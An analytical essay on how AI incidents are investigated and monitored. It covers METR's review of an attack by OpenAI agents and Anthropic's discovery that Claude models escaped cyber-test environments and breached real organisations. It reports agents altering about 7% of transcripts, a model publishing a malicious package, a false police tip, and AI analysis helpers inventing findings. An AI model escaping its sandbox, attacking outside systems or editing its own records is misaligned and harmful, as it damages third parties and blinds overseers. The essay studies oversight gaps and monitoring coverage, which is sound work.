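The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

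The investigators began with a much smaller collection of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They checked how complete it was by trying to trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the collection contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied the larger collection, which it had selected by searching for agents that interacted with the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. Any reviewer who receives selected logs could use this check, which needs only a second record of the same events.

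The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these by finding moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a clock command, and interpolating between them. The NTSB timed events from the Asiana recordings in much the same way, but METR had to count steps in the transcript instead of seconds on a tape, so one slow action could make the estimate inaccurate.

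They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. The test provides little evidence about accuracy in stretches with few known times, where the errors are likely to be largest. The reconstruction is accurate enough to show the attack spreading over several hours, but would often be too coarse to show which of two actions a few seconds apart came first.

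The investigators could read only a fraction of this material themselves, so they used AI agents to search and summarise it, with about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described a deceptive action without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators checked what they could, and say they noticed no deliberate lying but might have missed it. They also say that without AI the work would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

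Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the examined transcripts, so even a complete set of stored records was not a fully reliable account of what happened.

The resulting report is good evidence about the agents but contains very little about their overseers. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the May sighting and the 19 July response. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its investigation process. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to confirm its claims, so they neither support nor contradict its account of what the on-call staff knew.

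OpenAI could define the questions and redact the findings, so critics argue that the investigation was not independent. The investigators had to ask OpenAI for data rather than search its systems directly, and they could not query the internal model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators have a reason to avoid offending OpenAI, because it could decline to invite them back after another incident.

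METR acknowledges part of this. Its investigators write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report says so. They also regard the access as an excellent precedent, because OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

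The two views are less opposed than they sound. The investigators had generous access for studying how the agents behaved, and the completeness check makes those findings more credible. That access was inadequate for judging OpenAI's conduct, which the investigators never claimed to have done. Doing so would require the alert history, the responders' messages, interviews with the people on duty, and the freedom to publish the findings. The NTSB had a similar problem in its Royal Majesty investigation, where it could not compel witnesses or obtain important records.

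### Incidents that Anthropic found in stored transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the review as covering 141,006 runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. The earliest incident dated from April, about three months before the review.

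According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, two of the three organisations had not detected the activity when Anthropic told them about it on 27 July. This suggests that the incidents were hard for the organisations to detect, but it doesn't show what Anthropic's staff could have seen.

Anthropic's review succeeded, but the reviewers had advantages that staff lacked in April. They knew from OpenAI's case that such incidents happened, and they were looking for one kind of event. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) describes a search for evidence that models had reached the internet from test environments. Like radiologists who know they are looking at interval cancers, the reviewers could find evidence that a routine check might have missed.

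Anthropic's routine checks made discovery less likely still. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. It does not give the size of the sample. If a review covers a randomly chosen share s of the transcripts, the chance that it includes at least one of the six runs is

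1 − (1 − s)⁶

A 5% sample would include at least one of the six runs 26% of the time, and a 10% sample 47% of the time. To have a 90% chance, Anthropic would have had to sample about 32% of its transcripts, and the automated review would still have had to recognise the problem. Four of the runs affected the same organisation and the other two incidents had one run each, so a 10% sample would include all three incidents only about 0.3% of the time.

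Sampling transcripts after the event also finds failures too late to prevent them. IntelliNews reports that in one incident, a Claude model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded during the hour it was online. A reviewer who found the transcript the next day could have warned the victims but not prevented the downloads. Anthropic has since added to its internal tests a classifier meant to block escape attempts before they run, end the task and alert a person.

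Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer. As with OpenAI's 27 June alert, the failure came after the warning had reached a person. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings, but it has not said how many warnings each reviewer handled or how many were actually false.

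In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed another case that had gone unnoticed. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam, so the police had little reason to report the problem themselves. They later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

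A reviewer should separately judge two delays between Anthropic's April incident and its notifications in July. The first lasted until Anthropic found the incident, and judging it requires asking what monitoring the company had in place and whether a competent person using it would have noticed. The second lasted from then until Anthropic told the organisations. Hindsight matters much less in judging how soon it told them, because the company already knew what its models had done. For the organisations that Anthropic reached on 27 July, the second delay was at most six days, because the review that found the incident began only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.
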